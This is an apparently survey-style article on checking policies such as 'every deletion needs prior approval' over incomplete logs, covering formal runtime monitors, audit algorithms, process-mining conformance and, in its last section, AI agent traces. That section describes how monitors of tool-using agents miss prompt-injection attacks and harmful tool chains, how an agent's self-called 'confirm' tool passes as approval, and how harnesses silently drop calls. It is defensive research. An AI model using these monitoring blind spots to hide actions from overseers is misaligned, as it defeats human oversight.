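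SpecGuard instead uses 15 propositions, each about a single fact, such as whether the user has stated a harmful goal or whether the assistant has given procedural detail. Ten formulas describe forbidden patterns, four within one turn and six across two adjacent turns. Every pattern requires several observations, including substantive help from the assistant, so a harmful request alone never triggers an alarm. The monitor checks each reply before releasing it.

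Requiring several observations reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a pattern needs three propositions, and the classifier wrongly marks each one true in 5% of turns. If these errors are independent, all three occur together about once in 8,000 opportunities, so about 1.2% of conversations with 100 opportunities produce a false alarm. But if the classifier recognises each true proposition 90% of the time, it finds all three only 73% of the time. The errors may also be related. A harmless discussion of a sensitive subject could trigger all three propositions at once, which would remove most of the protection against false alarms.

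Li and colleagues report that SpecGuard detected attacks better than open-source guard models on several benchmarks while limiting false alarms. For each alarm, SpecGuard records the formula, the turns and the text behind each proposition, so an auditor can reproduce the verdict and confirm that the monitor applied the formula correctly to its labels. The auditor still has to read the text to decide whether the labels were right.

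### Learning a monitor from uncertain observations

Instead of correcting each proposition, engineers can learn a monitor that maps the instrument's whole output to an alarm. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, states the problem with four ingredients:

- d(s), the probability of a system trace s;
- μ(s)(o), the probability that the instruments produce the observed trace o when the system follows s;
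- r(s), the risk associated with s;
- a threshold λ.

The monitor should raise an alarm on o exactly when

Σ d(s) · μ(s)(o) · r(s) > λ,

where the sum covers all system traces. The sum weights each risk by the probability that s and o occur together, so a very rare observation may stay below the threshold even if it always means danger. Dividing by Σ d(s) · μ(s)(o) gives the risk once o has been observed.

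Junges, Seshia and Torfah (2025), in *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, learn such monitors from counterexamples, as is done for the verified monitors for hidden Markov models. The learner can also query whether the monitor should raise an alarm on a particular observed trace. They answer these queries using Markov decision processes that model the uncertainty. They report initial results in which the method learned accurate monitors on benchmarks from autonomous systems.

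The learned monitor can only be as good as μ. Because μ assigns probabilities to whole observed traces, it has to describe how errors in successive frames depend on each other, which a table of single-frame error rates does not.

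## Auditing compliance with policies over incomplete logs

Some facts that a policy depends on are never logged because no sensor or classifier reports them. The HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs how US healthcare organisations handle patients' data, allows a hospital to tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues call such conditions subjective, since they have no machine-readable form and a person has to judge them. Whether a disclosure was "for treatment" is another such condition.

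Such policies require an audit after the event. An online monitor reads each event once and keeps only what it will need later, whereas an auditor can repeatedly search logs that the organisation has already collected. The policies also cover all people, records and messages, and the number of possible messages is unlimited. The evidence may be spread over several organisations, as in health information exchanges, through which institutions share patient records. *Privacy-Preserving Audit for Broker-Based Health Information Exchange*, by Oh, Chun and colleagues, studies such exchanges.

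*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm called *reduce*, which checks as much of a policy as an incomplete log allows. It returns a *residual policy* containing what remains to be checked against a later log or by a human auditor.

### The log as a three-valued structure

The algorithm treats a log as a table that assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to every basic statement, such as "the service deleted record 7 at time 12". Garg and colleagues distinguish four reasons for "unknown":

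| Kind of incompleteness | What is unknown | Example for the deletion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Conditions that need human judgement | Whether a record was "obsolete", if the policy mentions this |
| Future | Everything after the last entry | Deletions next week |
| Spatial | Facts stored elsewhere | Approvals in another department's log |
| Past | Whether further events occurred | Deletions during a logging failure |

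A later log *extends* an earlier one if it changes only unknown values. A statement that was true or false keeps its value.

### Reducing the deletion rule

Suppose that every record needs its own approval. The rule is then "for every deletion of a record r at time t, there is an approval of r before t". The algorithm works through a policy from the outside in:

1. It replaces each basic statement with its truth value, or leaves it in place if the value is unknown.
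2. For "and" and "or", it reduces both sides.
3. For "every x that meets condition c satisfies φ", it looks up all x that meet c in the log, reduces φ for each of them and joins the results with "and". It then adds the original requirement for all other x, in case later logs contain more.
4. For "some x that meets c satisfies φ", it does the same with "or".

The storage service's log shows that it deleted record 7 at time 12 and record 9 at time 15. Another department holds the approvals, and the auditor does not have its log yet. The first audit returns three conditions:

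- there is an approval of record 7 before time 12;
- there is an approval of record 9 before time 15;
- every other deletion has an earlier approval.

The approvals log then arrives with one entry, an approval of record 7 at time 10. The second audit removes the first condition but keeps the second, because an approval of record 9 could still turn up elsewhere. If the auditor establishes that the approvals log is complete up to time 15, the second condition becomes false, and the deletion of record 9 is a violation. The third condition stays in the residual policy to cover deletions that are not yet in the log.

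Garg and colleagues prove that the residual policy is equivalent to the original one on every extension of the log, and that it contains only basic statements whose truth is unknown. However, like Kleene's connectives, the algorithm does not evaluate "p or not p" to true while p is unknown.

They also prove that every audit terminates, even when a policy covers infinitely many possible messages. The policy's designer must specify which values a program can look up from which others. For example, a program can read the names of the patients a message is tagged with, but it can't list every message that could be tagged with a given name. A quick check before the audit ensures that steps 3 and 4 never have to try infinitely many values. The deletion rule passes this check because the log contains finitely many deletions.

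Datta and colleagues also suggest using the algorithm before an action. The storage service could add a planned deletion to a copy of the log and run *reduce* on that copy. The residual policy would list what someone still has to check before the deletion goes ahead.

### Coverage of HIPAA and running times

The algorithm can process all 84 HIPAA clauses on disclosing patient data, although three of them require treating a whole subformula as one question for a human. The clauses contain 881 basic conditions, and 578 of these are subjective. Garg and colleagues estimate that modest changes, such as standard message formats, would make 402 of the subjective conditions machine-readable. That would leave 176, or 20% of the total. The clauses would then divide as follows:

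| Share of conditions the algorithm can settle | Clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50% to 80% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

These figures count clauses, not how often each clause applies, so they do not predict how much work an auditor would save. A machine-readable label also records only what the sender claimed, so a message tagged "treatment" may have had another purpose.

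Datta and colleagues describe a second algorithm for the questions that remain. It learns from past audits how often and how widely human auditors should check, accounting for the audit budget and the losses from violations.

The running time of *reduce* grows polynomially with the size of the log. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) tested an implementation on simulated logs and judged it fast enough for practical use. In *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues later compared a close variant of *reduce* with their online algorithm, *précis*, which keeps summaries of past events to avoid searching the log again. On synthetic logs, *précis* was up to 2.5 to 6.5 times faster for a policy based on HIPAA, and up to 1.5 times faster for one based on a US financial privacy law. They deliberately chose policies with many parts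 that *précis* could summarise. *Précis* needs complete information about every state it observes, so it cannot replace *reduce* when the log is incomplete.

### Logs that contradict each other

The guarantees for *reduce* assume that new information never overturns an old value. This assumption fails if the approval department's log contains a refusal for record 9 but the storage service's copy contains an approval.

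One solution is to add a fourth truth value. Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic has "true", "false", "neither" for a statement that no source mentions, and "both" for one on which sources disagree. An auditor can then distinguish a conflict, which requires investigating the disagreeing sources, from a gap, which requires finding another source. But the logic has some odd consequences. For example, if a deletion needs two approvals, and the sources disagree about the first and do not mention the second, "both approvals exist" evaluates to false.

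Another solution is to keep a separate statement for each source, such as "approved according to the approval department", and let the policy combine them. Three truth values are then enough. The next table shows three possible policies:

| Approval department | Storage service | Either source is enough | Both must confirm | Approval department decides, unless unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | true | false | false |
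| true | false | true | false | true |
| unknown | true | true | unknown | true |
| unknown | false | unknown | false | false |

If either source is enough, the storage service can justify its own deletions, whereas if both must confirm, one faulty log can turn an approved deletion into a violation. As Chowdhury and colleagues note, researchers have extended an existing monitoring algorithm to incomplete and inconsistent logs with a three-valued logic, so handling conflicts does not require a fourth value.

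### What MonPoly can check efficiently

That algorithm belongs to the research behind MonPoly, the monitor mentioned earlier for its speed on ordered messages. Its language is metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which extends MTL with statements about all or some data values. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, explain that MonPoly efficiently handles the formulas it can translate into operations on finite tables. For the deletion rule, it looks for records that satisfy

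delete(r) ∧ ¬(approve(r) at some earlier time).

It takes the table of records deleted at the current position and removes those that also appear in the table of approved records. Both tables are finite. The second half of the formula would not be allowed on its own, because infinitely many possible records have no approval.

The subtraction also treats every approval missing from the log as one that never happened. Unknown values make the calculation harder, since approvals may be unknown for infinitely many records. For this formula, a monitor could avoid this by considering only deleted records.

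*Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs* (Harvan, Basin and colleagues, 2013) describes a case study, supported by Google, that used MonPoly to check rules about system updates and access to sensitive resources on more than 35,000 computers. The logs covered two years and contained several billion entries. To make this feasible, the researchers divided the logs into slices and checked them in parallel. For example, if a rule requires every remote login session to end within 24 hours, each computer's sessions can form a separate slice.

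A slice must include all events that affect its verdicts, even those outside its period. For example, a slice for one week's deletions needs the approvals of the deleted records, however old they are. Harvan and colleagues prove that checking their slices finds the same violations as checking the whole log. The proof does not cover events that the computers failed to record, so the case study is evidence that auditing can handle very large logs, but it does not show that the logs were complete.

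MonPoly also needs its input in order, but Basin and colleagues list two related tools, POLIMON and TimelyMon, that accept unordered input.

### Which GDPR duties leave a trace

Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR*, went through the 99 articles of the EU's data protection regulation to find duties that a monitor can check. They excluded three groups:

- articles that do not concern an individual organisation's compliance, such as those on supervisory authorities;
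- duties that involve no observable system action, such as appointing a data protection officer;
- duties that require interpretation, such as keeping data accurate.

They expressed parts of eight articles in MFOTL. These cover consent and its withdrawal, access, deletion, restrictions on processing and other duties where one observable action must precede or follow another. For instance, an organisation may use personal data only if it has a legal basis. With the time limits omitted, the formula for consent is:

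use → (legal grounds at some earlier time) ∨ (¬withdrawal S consent)

Here S is the "since" operator, so the second part requires that the person consented and has not withdrawn consent since. A missing consent record causes a false alarm, as a missing approval does under the deletion rule, and a missing withdrawal record hides a violation. The monitor can confirm that the organisation claimed legal grounds, but not that the claim would hold up in court.

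Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on a log from industry and found actual violations. They first had to transform the log, because systems rarely record an event such as "consent withdrawn" under that name. They recommend that people inspect the contents of messages and documents, while machines check that the required actions took place.

Many systems record too little even for this. *Foundations for Auditing Assurance* (Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka) cites research showing that major health information systems do not log enough to determine whether an organisation complied with HIPAA. The paper attributes such omissions partly to developers who add logging code by hand and may forget relevant events. It describes how to rewrite a program automatically so that it provably records everything a logging specification requires.

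The paper's example is a hospital system that lets staff "break the glass", or override access controls, in an emergency. Nobody can predict whose data will leak, so the specification requires the system to record every patient file that someone reads after an override. The paper calls a log complete if it contains everything its specification requires, so a complete log can still give no reason for a read.

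### Is an unlogged approval absent or unknown?

After collecting all the evidence they can find, auditors still have to decide what a missing log entry means. Garg and colleagues allow auditors to assume at this point that anything not in the logs did not happen, but show that this assumption can produce false violations if the logs are incomplete.

Suppose a service carried out 10,000 deletions, each of a different record, and 9,900 of them had an approval. The storage log is complete, but the approvals log may have lost some entries:

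| Approvals lost | Deletions without a recorded approval | Share of these that were unapproved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| 2% | 298 | 34% |
| 20% | 2,080 | 4.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 1% |

With 2% of approvals lost, the auditor has the same 298 cases to examine under either assumption, but the assumptions handle unresolved cases differently. If missing approvals count as absent, 198 approved deletions become violations unless the staff who carried them out find other proof. If they count as unknown, the 100 unapproved deletions are not treated as violations, which harms the people whose records the service deleted. Under the second assumption, a department could also avoid violations by not recording approvals.

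The law sometimes determines how to treat a missing record. Arfelt and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires organisations to document the legal basis for each use of personal data, so a missing record of consent can breach that duty even if the person did consent. Because the organisation is responsible for the gap, it has a reason to improve its records.

Other rules limit what an organisation may keep, and Lu and colleagues note that this conflicts with accurate auditing. If a retention policy requires the approval department to erase entries after two years, the absence of an older approval is not evidence that the deletion was unapproved.

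The three-valued structure lets auditors choose, for each source and period, whether to treat a missing approval as absent or unknown. If the approval department numbers its entries, auditors can treat a missing approval as absent where the numbering has no gaps, and as unknown where entries are missing or erased. An approval that someone gave by phone and never entered leaves no gap, so treating it as absent is fair only if the policy requires staff to record every approval.

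## Checking uncertain event logs against declarative process models

Process mining analyses business processes from their event logs. A log consists of *cases*, each a single run of the process, such as a loan application or a hospital stay. The analysis usually starts after the cases have finished. Conformance checking compares each case with a model of the process. Because many cases deviate slightly, analysts usually want to know where and how far a case deviates, as well as whether it does.

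### Constraints on finished cases

A model in the language Declare is a set of constraints, and a case complies if it satisfies all of them (*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, 2020). Analysts make each constraint by filling in a template. For example, co-existence(a, b) requires that a and b both occur or that neither does (*Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery*, 2025). The template precedence(a, b) forbids b before the first a, so precedence(approve, delete) is the deletion rule.

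Declare models are "open", because they allow everything that no constraint forbids, whereas procedural models, such as flowcharts and Petri nets, are "closed" and allow only the steps they show.

Declare uses LTL over finite traces. At the last position, X φ is false, and F φ is true only if φ holds by the end of the trace. A complete record therefore always gets a definite verdict. The choice between strong and weak "until" made no difference to the three-state monitor, but it matters here because a finished case with neither an *approve* nor a *delete* satisfies only the weak version.

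### Measuring deviation with alignments

An *alignment* pairs the events of a case with the steps of an execution that the model allows. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of move:

- A synchronous move matches an event with the same step in the model.
- A log move skips an event that the model does not allow at that point.
- A model move inserts a step that the case lacks.

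With the standard costs, synchronous moves cost 0 and all other moves cost 1. An optimal alignment is then the smallest set of insertions and removals that makes the case conform. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignments the state-of-the-art technique for conformance checking.

Under the deletion rule, a trace with a lone *delete* is one edit away from a compliant trace, since the analyst can either remove the *delete* or insert an *approve* before it. Three unapproved deletions also give a distance of 1, because one inserted *approve* covers them all. The distance therefore doesn't measure the number of breaches or the harm they did. If inserting an *approve* counted as 5 edits, the distance for the three deletions would be 3, because removing them would take fewer edits.

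Finding the optimal alignment is a shortest-path problem. For the deletion rule, each node of the search graph pairs a position in the trace with one of the monitor's three states, so a case with m events needs at most 3(m + 1) nodes. Petri nets with many parallel branches can have exponentially more states.

### Best-case and worst-case costs

Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2020), in *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data*, compute bounds on the conformance cost for logs that record uncertainty about their events. An event may have a set of possible activities, an interval of possible times, or a question mark, which means that it may not have happened. The bounds apply to what they call "strong" uncertainty, where only the possible values are known, as opposed to "weak" uncertainty, where the probabilities of those values are known too.

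Suppose that a second constraint allows at most one *delete* per case, and the log contains:

| Day | Activity | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *delete* | perhaps |
| 5 to 8 | *approve* or *other* | yes |
| 7 | *delete* | yes |

There are eight compatible traces, with these alignment costs:

| Middle entry of the log | Cost without the day-3 *delete* | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| *approve*, before the day-7 *delete* | 0 | 1 |
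| *other*, before the day-7 *delete* | 1 | 2 |
| *approve*, after the day-7 *delete* | 1 | 2 |
| *other*, after the day-7 *delete* | 1 | 2 |

The best case is 0 and the worst is 2, so the verdict is "unknown". It would be "violated" if the best case were above 0 and "satisfied" if the worst case were 0. Unlike the verdict, the bounds also show how serious the deviation could be.

Pegoraro and colleagues find the best case without listing every trace. They build a *behaviour net*, a Petri net that can produce exactly the compatible traces, and align it with the process model in one search. On artificial logs from models with 20 steps, where uncertainty of each kind affected 5% of events, listing the traces took roughly a thousand times as long. The behaviour net does not speed up finding the worst case.

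They also applied the bounds to an intensive care unit in an Italian hospital. In one case, the log gave only the date of the patient's triage, and the cost was between 0 and 2. In another, the end of a consultation and three steps of a radiology exam had no timestamps, and the cost was between 0 and 6. The researchers placed these four events between triage and dismissal because the process owners knew that radiology takes place then. This reduced the number of possible orders, but the check could not detect an exam done before triage.

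### Encoding the problem for a solver

An uncertain case can have infinitely many compatible traces, for instance when an amount is known only to lie between 1 and 6.5. *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (Felli, Gianola and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses an SMT solver to choose the trace. For each event, the solver chooses whether to drop it, which activity it was, when it happened and its position in the order. It also chooses the steps and data values of a run of the model. The constraints require the order to agree with the times and the model to allow the run.

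The solver then minimises the alignment cost. Let d(i, j) be the cost of aligning the first i events with the first j steps. It is the smallest of four sums:

- d(i−1, j−1) + the cost of matching event i with step j;
- d(i−1, j) + the cost of a log move;
- d(i−1, j) + the cost of dropping event i as something that never happened;
- d(i, j−1) + the cost of a model move.

Each event has a confidence c, and each of its possible activities has a confidence p. Felli and colleagues stress that these values are degrees of trust in the record, not probabilities. In their standard setting, the penalty is c for dropping an uncertain event and (1 − c) + (1 − p) for matching it perfectly.

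In Felli and colleagues' example, the solver keeps two events. The first has c = 0.25 and p = 1, and the second has c = 0.9 and p = 0.8, so the penalties are 0.75 and 0.3. One missing step adds 1, for a total of 2.05. Without the penalties, the best-case cost is 1. An analyst needs both the total and the best-case cost, because the total combines uncertainty about the log with deviation from the model. The problem is NP-complete. They implemented the encoding in a tool called cocomot but left performance tests to later work.

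### Recovering the likeliest trace

Some logs, called *stochastically known*, give a probability for every possible activity. *Uncertain Process Data with Probabilistic Knowledge* (2021) gives the example of a kitchen where a camera films a cook and a neural network estimates what the cook is doing.

The simplest way to recover a trace is to take the most likely activity for each event. Zheng, Papapanagiotou and Fleuriot (2022), in *Alignment-based conformance checking over probabilistic events*, show how this can cause errors in a system that monitors an older person at home. If the sensor data give "answering the phone" a probability of 34% and "drinking from a cup" 33%, the system will choose the phone call and may raise a false alarm about dehydration. A model of the person's routine could correct the error.

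Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal (2022), in *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs*, include the probabilities in the alignment. A match with an activity of probability p costs

1 − e^(1 − 1/p),

which is 0 for p = 1, about 0.63 for p = 0.5 and almost 1 for p = 0.1. They object to using the best-case cost as a measure of conformance because it tends to fall as the log becomes less certain. More possible traces mean a better chance that one of them conforms, so a worse camera would make the cook look more compliant. In their test on a bank's loan applications, they altered 30% of the events and then made a growing share of events uncertain. The best-case cost fell, while the cost under their method rose.

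However, their method can still accept very unlikely events. Zheng and colleagues point out that it matches an event with the step the model expects as long as the probability is not zero, which can discard true deviations. Suppose that an event is an *approve* with probability 1% and *other* with probability 99%, and a certain *delete* follows. For the deletion rule, the three cost functions give:

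| Cost function | Cost if *approve* | Cost if *other* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | just under 1 | 1.01 | approved |
| Felli and colleagues, with 1% and 99% as confidences | 0.99 | 1.01 | approved |
| Zheng and colleagues, ε = 0.4 | 4.61 | 0.93 | violation |

The first two functions choose the approval however small its probability, because the penalty for its uncertainty never exceeds the penalty for a deviation. Zheng and colleagues instead assign −log p to a match and add −log ε for every log or model move. In this example, their method accepts the approval only if p/(1 − p) > ε, so with ε = 0.4 its probability must exceed 29%. A smaller ε gives the model more weight, and at ε = 0.01 even the 1% approval would pass. The analyst's choice of ε therefore affects which violations the method finds.

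*Stochastic Alignments* (2025) also weighs the probability of each path through the model against the alignment cost, with an adjustable balance between the two. The method was fast enough on 1,040 pairs of models and traces from four real logs.

Neural networks now recover traces more accurately than alignment does. Matyash, Gal and Senderovich (2025), in *DDTR*, use a diffusion model, a type of network first developed to generate images by gradually removing noise. It starts with a random trace and refines it in 500 steps, guided by the recorded probabilities and, optionally, a process model. They trained it on 75% of each dataset, with the true traces supplied, and tested it on the rest. SKTR is an earlier method based on alignment:

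| Dataset | Likeliest activity | SKTR | DDTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Salads (cooking videos) | 77.4% | 89% | 93.7% |
| GTEA (cooking videos) | 75.1% | 79% | 98.8% |
| Breakfast (cooking videos) | 73.7% | 81% | 93.1% |
| BPI 2012 (loan applications, artificial noise) | 77.8% | 93.5% | 99.7% |
| BPI 2019 (purchase orders, artificial noise) | 78.4% | 86.6% | 98.2% |

These figures measure accuracy over all events, so rare violations barely affect them. If one event in 1,000 deviates from the model, a method that replaces every deviation with the expected step can still be 99.9% accurate. An auditor would need the accuracy on the deviating events alone.

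### Constraints that hold in a share of cases

Constraints can also have probabilities. Maggi, Montali and Peñaloza (2019), in *Temporal Logics Over Finite Traces with Uncertainty (Full Version)*, developed a probabilistic logic for finite traces. They and Anti Alman later built process-mining methods for probabilistic Declare constraints. *Enjoy the Silence* (2023) defines a probabilistic Declare specification as a set of such constraints. If precedence(approve, delete) has probability 0.95, the traces that satisfy it must have a total probability of 0.95.

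The constraints can conflict even if each is possible alone. Suppose 90% of cases contain a *delete* and only 70% contain an *approve*. At least 20% of cases then have a *delete* without an *approve*, so the precedence constraint can hold in at most 80%. To find such conflicts, an analyst can list every combination of satisfied and violated constraints, give impossible combinations a probability of zero, and solve linear equations for the probabilities of the others. With n constraints, there may be 2ⁿ combinations.

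These probabilities describe how the process varies, not how reliable the log is. A case with an unapproved deletion does not contradict a 95% constraint, since it may belong to the expected 5%. Such a constraint suits a guideline with legitimate exceptions better than a rule that every deletion must follow. Maggi and colleagues note that existing discovery tools can learn a fragment of their logic from logs, but recording errors also affect the learned values. If every case has one approved deletion and the log has lost 5% of the approvals, the learned probability is 95%, and the missing approvals look like normal behaviour.

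### Hypothesising the missing events

A question mark can express that a recorded event may not have happened, but not that an event is missing from the log. For missing events, Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016), in *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, use *abduction*, which looks for hypotheses that would explain an observation. Analysts first mark each activity as always, never or possibly observable, depending on whether the log records it. If approvals are possibly observable, the deletion rule becomes:

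H(delete, t) → (E(approve, s) ∧ s < t) ∨ (ABD(approve, s) ∧ s < t)

Here H marks an event in the log, E an event that the log should contain, and ABD a hypothesised event. A *delete* at time t requires an *approve* at an earlier time s, either in the log or as a hypothesis. A case is *strongly compliant* if it complies without hypotheses, *conditionally compliant* if some set of hypotheses makes it comply, and *non-compliant* if no such set exists.

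For a case whose log contains only a *delete*, the result depends on how approvals are marked:

| Approvals are observable | Result |
|---|---|
| always | non-compliant |
| possibly | conditionally compliant |
| never | conditionally compliant |

Conditional compliance shows only that at least one compatible trace satisfies the rule. Even strong compliance does not prove that the original trace satisfied it, because the log may have left out an unapproved *delete* if deletions are only possibly observable.

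Chesani and colleagues tested the method on the admissions process of a German university, with 29 activities and an added loop and parallel branch. One case had 15 recorded events and at most 32 in total. Without any information about which activities the log records, the method took 11 minutes to classify this case as compliant and 3.8 hours to find all 36 completions. When the observability of half the activities was known, each task took about one second. Some other searches took more than four hours.

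### What a repaired log can hide

Chesani and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is correct and the log may be incomplete. This is reasonable for an analyst reconstructing typical routes through a process but poor for an auditor, because a mismatch can also mean that someone broke the rule. If the repair inserts whatever events the rule requires, the check becomes circular, as with the monitor whose model allowed only approved deletions.

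Choosing the most likely explanation for each case does not solve this problem. In the earlier audit example with 2% of approvals lost, 198 of the 298 deletions without a recorded approval had been approved. If nothing distinguishes these cases, a repair that picks the more likely explanation inserts an approval in all 298. This is correct for 198 of them, but it removes the other 100 violations from the log. Recording a 34% probability of a violation for each case would preserve the expected total of about 100.

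An analyst can reduce the danger that repairing a log will hide violations by using only constraints other than the one under test and marking every inserted event. A residual policy is also safer because it lists an unproven approval as something still to check. To test a recovery method, researchers can add known violations to complete logs, introduce gaps and noise, repair the logs, and count how many of the violations remain.

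*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) estimates the number of missing events without assuming that anyone followed the model. It uses capture-recapture, which estimates the total from the overlap between logs. Suppose that an approvals log contains 80 approvals and an email archive contains 90, with 72 in both. The archive contains 72 of the log's 80 approvals, or 90%. If the two sources lose events independently, there were about 90/0.9 = 100 approvals, of which about two are in neither source. The estimate does not identify which deletions the missing approvals covered, and it will be too low if the same fault removes events from both sources.

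## Judging AI agents from incomplete execution records

An AI agent carries out a task by letting a language model choose which tools to call, for instance to search a database or delete a record. A program called the harness passes these calls to the tools and returns the results to the model. It usually also writes the trace, which contains the user's messages, the model's replies, and the name, arguments and result of each tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents as parts of a trace.

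An incomplete trace of an AI agent's run often doesn't show whether anyone approved a tool call, when the call happened or what it changed. It may also omit effects outside the logged tools. For example, it may record a call that starts a script but not the hundreds of files the script deletes. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a trace that would include the effects of scripts, the calls the system refused, and each human approval or denial.

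Harnesses can also drop events without any sign of it in the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of five harnesses with a second log kept outside the harness. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records lacked calls that the model had made, for this and one other reason. The refused calls had no effect, but an auditor checking whether the agent tried to delete something would not find a refused attempt. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

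### Replaying benchmark records through MonPoly

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested what the monitor MonPoly can find in records published by agent benchmarks, without running any agents themselves. Their main rule extends the deletion rule to five kinds of risky action: destroying data, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. Each action needs an earlier approval in the same run. A script sorted the tool calls into these classes by keywords in the tools' names, and counted a call as an approval if the tool's name contained a word such as "confirm" or "approve".

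| Benchmark | Contents | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Runs of GPT-4o, most with a malicious instruction hidden in the data it reads | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | Chains of calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step | 71.8% of 483 | The benchmark has none |
| R-Judge | Agent records with a "safe" or "unsafe" label | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

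The figure for R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe records are harmful for what the agent wrote, such as bad advice, and the rule covers only actions. For STAC, four monitors flagged the same 347 chains. This agreement confirms that MonPoly applied the rule correctly, but because all four monitors read the same event stream, it doesn't confirm that the script classified the tools correctly.

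Chain 395 of STAC shows how much depends on the classification. The agent made four calls:

| Call | Event for the monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| search_db | none | unknown |
| read | none | unknown |
| confirm_for_deletion | *approve* | satisfied |
| delete | *delete* | satisfied |

The verdicts come from the three-state monitor for the deletion rule; MonPoly raised no alarm. STAC contains only attacks, so the deletion is the harmful step, and the monitor missed it. The only evidence of an approval was the name of a tool that the agent itself called. The script also dropped the arguments, so the events do not show which record the confirmation concerned.

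An early version of the keyword list caused a similar error on a larger scale. It included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matches "invite_user_to_slack". The script therefore counted 595 calls to two Slack tools as approvals, and each one silenced all later alarms in its run. Detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1% after Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and an error with read-only tools.

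### Why the rule only detected risky actions

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval event, so every action meets the condition "no earlier approval" and the monitor flags every risky action. A list of risky tool names would have given the same verdicts. The rule works badly where legitimate tasks use the same tools as attacks. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

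Better logging would not remove these false alarms. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve a proposed action and there is no approval to log. STAC chains average 2.6 user messages, but an approval precedes the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains.

Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to ask before changing anything, to check whether agent records always look like this. Its runs average 7.1 user messages, and in 52.5% of the 1,980 runs the user gave permission before the agent made a change. These approvals are sentences in the conversation, not tool calls, so a monitor would need something like a language model to label them. The benchmark contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many attacks a monitor would catch.

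More specific rules can help even without approvals. For the banking tasks, the researchers tried a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared in earlier account data:

| Rule for transfers | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Flag transfers to unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

The sample of harmless runs is small, but the result also holds for other models. Across 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 alarms. However, the rule relies on the trace's record of where a payee's details came from, and an attacker may be able to falsify that record.

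### A trace format with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. Under a deletion rule that requires separate and recent approvals, the fields could serve as follows:

| Fields | What they could show |
|---|---|
| timestamp, session_id | When the deletion happened and in which session |
| actor | Who or what carried it out |
| tool, action | Which tool the agent called and what kind of action it was |
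| object, recipient | Which record the agent deleted or, for a message or payment, who received it |
| source, trust_domain | Where the information behind the call came from and whether to trust it |
| approval_id | Which approval covers the deletion |
| state_before, state_after | Whether the record was there before and gone afterwards |

The three attack benchmarks record the tool and the action. They identify the object in 34% to 47% of records and the recipient in 6% to 58%. None has real timestamps, approval numbers, session numbers, states or trust domains. The harness could record all of these when each call is made, but the approval field stays empty if nobody can approve anything. No field can reveal an event that the harness did not log.

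### Two histories with the same records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general limit on what incomplete execution records can establish. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every deletion its agent made in March, and the only evidence is the agent's own log, which shows two deletions, both approved. These may have been the only deletions, but the log would be the same if the agent had also made an unapproved deletion and left it out.

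The log is the same in both histories, so an auditor's decision rule must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong if the hidden deletion happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". In the terms used for gaps, both histories are compatible traces of the same record.

The argument applies even to an accurate and complete log, because the auditor cannot rule out an unrecorded action. No sound rule can confirm compliance from records that only the audited party writes. Digital signatures and hash chains do not change this. A hash chain links each entry to the previous one, which exposes later edits but not events that were never logged. Dai and colleagues tested this by making one harness omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain passed verification in all 28.

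### Proving a violation and proving compliance

An independent record can distinguish the two histories. If every deletion has to go through the storage service, and the people who run the agent can't alter that service's log, the hidden deletion appears there. A separate approval system can record who approved which deletion. The auditor needs different evidence for each verdict:

| Verdict on the claim | Evidence needed |
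|---|---|
| Contradicted | A reliable record of one deletion, and a complete approvals log with no approval for it |
| Supported | A record that would show every deletion, and an independent approval for each one |

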